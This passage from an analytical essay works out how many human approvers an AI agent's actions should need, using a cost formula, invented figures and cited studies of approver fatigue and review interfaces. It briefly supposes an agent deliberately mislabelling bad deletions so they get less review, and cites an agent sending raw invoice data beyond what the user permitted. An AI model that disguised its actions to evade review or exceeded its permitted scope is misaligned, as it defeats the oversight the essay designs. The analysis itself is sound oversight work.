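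Under the theory, the right number of approvers depends on how often they err, how often they make the same mistakes, and how much harm a wrong approval or a delay does. None of the four rules cites an estimate of any of these. The rules may rest on unpublished reasons. Two is the smallest number that prevents one person from acting alone, and an auditor can easily check for two names. These are decent reasons to prefer two approvers to one, but they don't explain why a third would not be worth having.

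The weapons directive's three approvals seem to follow from how the department divides its work, with one official each for policy, the armed forces, and technology or purchasing. That could be a good basis for requiring three approvals if each official knew something the others did not. But a fourth office, such as the one that oversees weapons testing, might have as strong a claim to a veto. Its director approves the test plans for major weapons and evaluates whether the weapons have met the testing standards, but is not one of the three officials who must approve the weapon.

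Better numbers would require records of what approvers missed. The Senate committee's draft would create a collection of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in military AI. If it also recorded who had approved each system and who had objected, the department could estimate how often its reviewers are wrong and how often more than one is wrong about the same system.

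## What numbers come out for actions of different urgency and reversibility?

With the invented figures below, the imaginary firm should let agents pay small refunds and cut off part of the network without approval. It should require one approval for a software release and five for deleting the only copy of valuable records. The first two answers hold over a wide range of assumptions, but the answer for deletions is sensitive to them. If even a few bad requests can fool every approver, refusing all such deletions costs less than requiring any number of approvals.

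### The calculation

The firm sends each request to a pool of six approvers, and the first k people to answer must all approve. One request in 100 is bad. As in earlier examples, each person independently approves 20% of bad requests and 90% of good ones. The average loss per request, in dollars, is

0.01 × H × 0.2^k + 0.99 × B × (1 − 0.9^k) + 50k + d × T(k).

H is the harm from a bad action, B is the loss from refusing a good one, and d is the cost of each minute's delay. Each review costs $50 of an approver's time. T(k) is the average wait for k answers if each person takes 20 minutes on average. For k from zero to six, T(k) is 0, 3.3, 7.3, 12.3, 19, 29 and 49 minutes. The four terms are the costs of wrong approvals, wrong refusals, reviewing and waiting.

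| | Refund | Release | Network cut-off | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | $100 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $20 million |
| B | $40 | $1,000 | $1 million | $2,000 |
| d | $0 | $1 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Loss with no approver | **$1** | $500 | **$2,000** | $200,000 |
| One approver | $54 | **$252** | $116,000 | $40,248 |
| Two | $108 | $315 | $225,000 | $8,476 |
| Three | $161 | $435 | $330,000 | $2,287 |
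| Four | $214 | $560 | $436,000 | $1,201 |
| Five | $266 | $685 | $551,000 | **$1,125** |
| Six | $319 | $813 | $709,000 | $1,241 |
| Refusing every request | $40 | $990 | $990,000 | $1,980 |

Refunds wouldn't be worth reviewing even if reviews were free, because one approver would prevent $0.80 of harm per request but cause about $4 of harm by refusing good refunds.

For a release, the first approver prevents $400 of harm and costs about $152 in wrong refusals, time and delay. A second would prevent only another $80 and cost $143.

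Waiting for one person to approve a network cut-off costs about $17,000 in delay and $99,000 in wrong refusals, to avoid mistakes that cost an average of $2,000. The agent should therefore act at once and let people review the cut-off afterwards. One reviewer should not be able to reconnect the network alone. If she knew no more than she would have known before the cut-off, she would wrongly reconnect it in 10% of real attacks, which again costs $99,000. If four reviewers must all agree to reconnect, the review saves about $520 per request after paying for their time. Reviewers who have an hour of network logs should do better.

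If approval must be unanimous, five approvers are best for a deletion, although they refuse 41% of good deletions. The firm can accept that because a wrong refusal costs only $2,000. Asking all six and allowing one refusal is better still, and reduces the loss to $846. The formula covers only unanimous rules, so it misses this option.

### When a request fools everyone

The figure of $1,125 depends on the approvers making mistakes independently. Suppose instead that every approver would approve the same 2% of bad deletions, perhaps because the agent's request leaves out a crucial fact. Each person still approves 20% of bad deletions overall, so each approves about 18.4% of the others.

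| Approvers | Loss if mistakes are independent | Loss if 2% of bad deletions fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Three | $2,287 | $5,901 |
| Four | $1,201 | $5,104 |
| Five | $1,125 | $5,102 |
| Six | $1,241 | $5,235 |

Four approvers now do as well as five, and about $4,000 of the loss comes from requests that no number of approvers would stop. Refusing every deletion costs only $1,980, so the firm should keep its records and pay for the storage. Refusing every deletion is cheaper once more than about 0.4% of bad deletions would get past any number of approvers, and a firm would struggle to show that its own rate is lower.

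*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model, in which review cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible. The firm could prevent such harm by keeping a backup that the agent cannot delete. If the backup fails one time in 100, the expected harm from a bad deletion falls from $20 million to $200,000. Two approvers are then enough, and the loss is about $580 plus the cost of the backup, even if 2% of bad requests still fool every approver.

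### Tired or badly informed approvers

Real approvers may be much worse than the ones in the example. For its August 2026 announcement about Claude Code, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not protecting their own systems, and Anthropic was making the case for an automatic check that it sells, so the result may understate how careful people are at work.

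*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) found better performance among 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests. With a short description of the next action, they approved 55% of unsafe requests and 91.7% of legitimate ones. The best of four interfaces showed the user's original instructions, the exact action and its combined effect with earlier steps. People using it approved 24.2% of unsafe requests and 85.8% of legitimate ones. People using a plain log of the same facts approved 32.5% of unsafe requests, and the difference from the best interface could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, which probably kept people more alert than they would be at work.

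The next table shows the formula's results for these rates, again assuming that mistakes are independent. Anthropic did not report how often its testers approved harmless commands, so the last row uses the 97% approval rate of Claude Code's ordinary users.

| Approvers | Bad requests each approves | Good requests each approves | Best choice for a release | Best choice for a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
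| As assumed above | 20% | 90% | One approver, $252 | Five approvers, $1,125 |
| Hossain and colleagues, best interface | 24.2% | 85.8% | One approver, $315 | Five approvers, $1,475 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 55% | 91.7% | One approver, $411 | Refuse all, $1,980 |
| Anthropic's testers | 86.4% | 97% | No approver, $500 | Refuse all, $1,980 |

With six approvers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the loss would be about $84,000 per deletion, twice the loss with one careful approver. For releases, asking one inattentive approver costs slightly more than asking nobody. Tired approvers therefore don't always justify a higher threshold. A firm may do better to remove the approval step or fix whatever is tiring them.

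The automatic check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. If a check that good screened the firm's requests first, without blocking good ones, releases would need no approver and would lose $55 each. Deletions would need three approvers instead of five. These figures hold only if the check catches bad releases and deletions as well as it caught the test commands, and Anthropic's test does not show that it would.

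Tired approvers may also answer more slowly. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code on GitHub. Their earliest reviews ended in approval 27.9% of the time and their latest 42.4%, while their comments became fewer and shorter. The AI may have improved over the seven months, but the drop in comments suggests that people were also checking less. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. If the firm's approvers were that slow, the first answer from a pool of six would take more than three hours on average. Getting one approval for a release would still be worthwhile, with a loss of $444. If the firm had to wait for one named person, the loss would be about $1,400, and releasing the software without asking would be better.

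The $50 charge for a review doesn't include the effect on the approver's next review. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 requests. Sending every action to that reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, and sending only 64% of actions cut that to 42%. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it illustrates the problem without measuring it. It still gives the firm another reason not to send refunds to the people who review deletions.

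Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically.

### A less reliable agent, or a wrong estimate of harm

As Li and Hai recommend, the firm can work out the range of costs over which each threshold remains best. The table shows such ranges for H and then for the share of bad requests, changing one input at a time. It assumes independent mistakes and compares only thresholds from zero to six.

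| Action | Best threshold | Range of H | Range of the bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0 | Up to $6,700 | Up to 64% |
| Release | 1 | $19,000 to $89,000 | 0.4% to 1.8% |
| Network cut-off | 0 | Up to $14.5 million | Up to 45% |
| Deletion | 5 | $14 million to $65 million | 0.7% to 3.2% |

The firm's estimates for refunds and cut-offs can therefore be badly wrong without changing its rule. It should ask one person to approve a cut-off only if a mistaken cut-off would do more than about $14.5 million of harm, which might be the case if that part of the network ran a hospital's equipment.

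The cut-off result also depends on most requests being right. In the earlier example of a suspected attack, nine alerts in ten were false alarms, and at that rate asking one approver first is better under the formula. The $200,000 harm is ten hours of lost service at the earlier rate of $20,000 an hour. But if the cut-off ends after an hour unless people extend it, a mistake costs $20,000, and acting at once is again better than waiting.

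A small drop in the agent's reliability would raise the best number of approvers for releases and deletions. If 2% of releases were bad instead of 1%, two approvers would be best, though keeping one would cost only $18 more per request. If 5% of deletions were bad, the firm would need all six approvers.

The clarity of instructions may affect reliability more than the stakes do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 2,208 versions of routine maintenance instructions. Among runs in which the agent acted, 9.6% affected the wrong target when the instruction named one exact target, compared with 75.1% when it named the target most vaguely. Making the action more dangerous barely changed how often the agents acted (64.0% of the time, compared with 65.5%). The test removed the usual approval steps and used many vague instructions on purpose, so these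 are not everyday failure rates.

The firm would need three approvers if 9.6% of releases were bad. If 75.1% were bad, it should refuse every release and ask someone to name the target, because rewriting one sentence takes less work than finding four people to judge a guess.

A wrong estimate of H usually has a limited effect, because H must rise roughly fivefold before one more approver is worthwhile. But underestimating H costs more than overestimating it. If the firm values its archive at $2 million when it is worth $20 million, it will require three approvals instead of five and lose an extra $1,162 per request. The opposite mistake costs an extra $220 per request. When the firm is unsure how large a permanent loss would be, it should therefore lean towards the higher figure.

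### What the formula leaves out

The formula is for approvers who want what is best for the firm. Suppose instead that three of the five people who approve a deletion always vote as their manager wishes. If the manager makes mistakes as often as any other approver, five signatures protect the firm only as well as three would, and the loss rises from $1,125 to $2,387. This is again more than the cost of refusing everything. The formula also leaves out any favours approvers demand in return for their consent.

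It also assumes that each action is categorised correctly. If 3% of deletions were mislabelled as releases and so needed only one approver, the average loss per deletion would roughly double to $2,300. The loss would rise further if an agent deliberately mislabelled its bad deletions.

The category can also be wrong when the danger comes from earlier steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice data into a file and asks to send that instead. The request looks low-risk because the recipient and the tool are both permitted. In their tests, software that tracked where each file's contents came from detected 89.2% of the violations, so a firm could use something similar to assign the category.

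The formula also doesn't account for mistakes that build on one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a conceptual model in which harm per action rises as more actions go unreviewed, because later actions rely on earlier errors. In its example, reviewing about a fifth of actions is best, even though each review costs three times as much as the harm it is meant to prevent. The size of this effect is an assumption, but the effect is still a reason to check a sample of refunds, since one wrong entry in the refund policy could cause hundreds of wrong payments.

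Some harms, such as a death or the loss of a unique historical record, have no defensible price. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends giving errors a monetary value only where evidence supports the figure, and otherwise sorting them by severity and capping the rate of critical ones. It also warns against relying on averages, because many correct minor details can hide one critical error.

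The firm could decide, for example, that at most one deletion request in a million may lead to a wrongful deletion. If one request in 100 is bad and approvers err independently, six approvals are enough. But if 2% of bad requests fool everyone, one request in 5,000 leads to a wrongful deletion however many people approve. To meet its limit, the firm must then take away the agent's power to delete or make sure another copy survives.

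### How a firm could estimate each input

The firm can estimate the share of bad requests by having careful investigators examine a random sample, including requests that approvers passed. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate that ten clean approvals in a row cannot rule out a failure rate of 25.9% with 95% confidence. By the same formula, ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 clean cases, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. Similar requests provide less evidence, because one misunderstanding can affect them all. Taneja and Weber also point out that a record of approved actions partly measures the approvers, who may have stopped the bad ones. It cannot show how the agent would behave without them.

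People may also disagree about what counts as bad. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions. The most relaxed reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious reviewer called 45 safe. The firm should write down its standard for what is bad before it starts counting.

When the firm switches models, the old rate may no longer apply. OpenAI's *predicting llm safety before release by simulating deployment* describes running a new model on conversations from real use and using the rate of misbehaviour as a forecast that the developer can check after release. A firm could do the same by replaying last month's tasks with the new model in a copy of its systems.

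Past failures are also a poor guide to kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. A classic estimate of the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases. If five kinds of failure had each appeared exactly once in 1,000 requests, the estimate would be 0.5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on this chance that stays valid even if a developer checks it after every test and stops testing when it looks low enough.

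The firm can measure the approvers' error rates with planted requests, as described earlier. It should plant good requests as well as bad ones, because otherwise someone who refuses everything would get a perfect score. Bad requests should be rare, as they are in real work. For deletions, the share of bad requests that fool all the approvers matters more than any one person's error rate. If none of 100 planted bad deletions fools them all, the true share could still be almost 3%, far above the 0.4% at which refusing everything becomes the better choice.

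**Harm and lost benefit.** To estimate H, the firm can add up the cost of repairs, lost business and legal claims, and multiply by the number of people or systems a mistake would reach. Records of other firms' accidents help identify what could go wrong. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving agents, 72 of which caused harm in real use. In 27 of the 199, an agent took a high-impact action for which a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope. Such a catalogue cannot give a failure rate, because it does not count actions that went well. If the agent can try again tomorrow, B is only a day's lost benefit plus the cost of another review.

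The $50 for reviewing could represent half an hour of work at $100 an hour, and the firm can substitute its own figures. Software can record how long each approver takes to answer, and the firm should use the times from nights, weekends and busy days when it sets rules for emergencies. Reid and colleagues also suggest tracking how long requests wait in the queue and how often approvers overrule the agent. The cost of delay is hardest to measure for attacks, because the firm may have few past cases. It can ask its security staff for a low and a high estimate and check whether the rule changes between them. With the figures above, the cut-off would stay at no approvers even if delay cost nothing, because wrong refusals alone cost so much.
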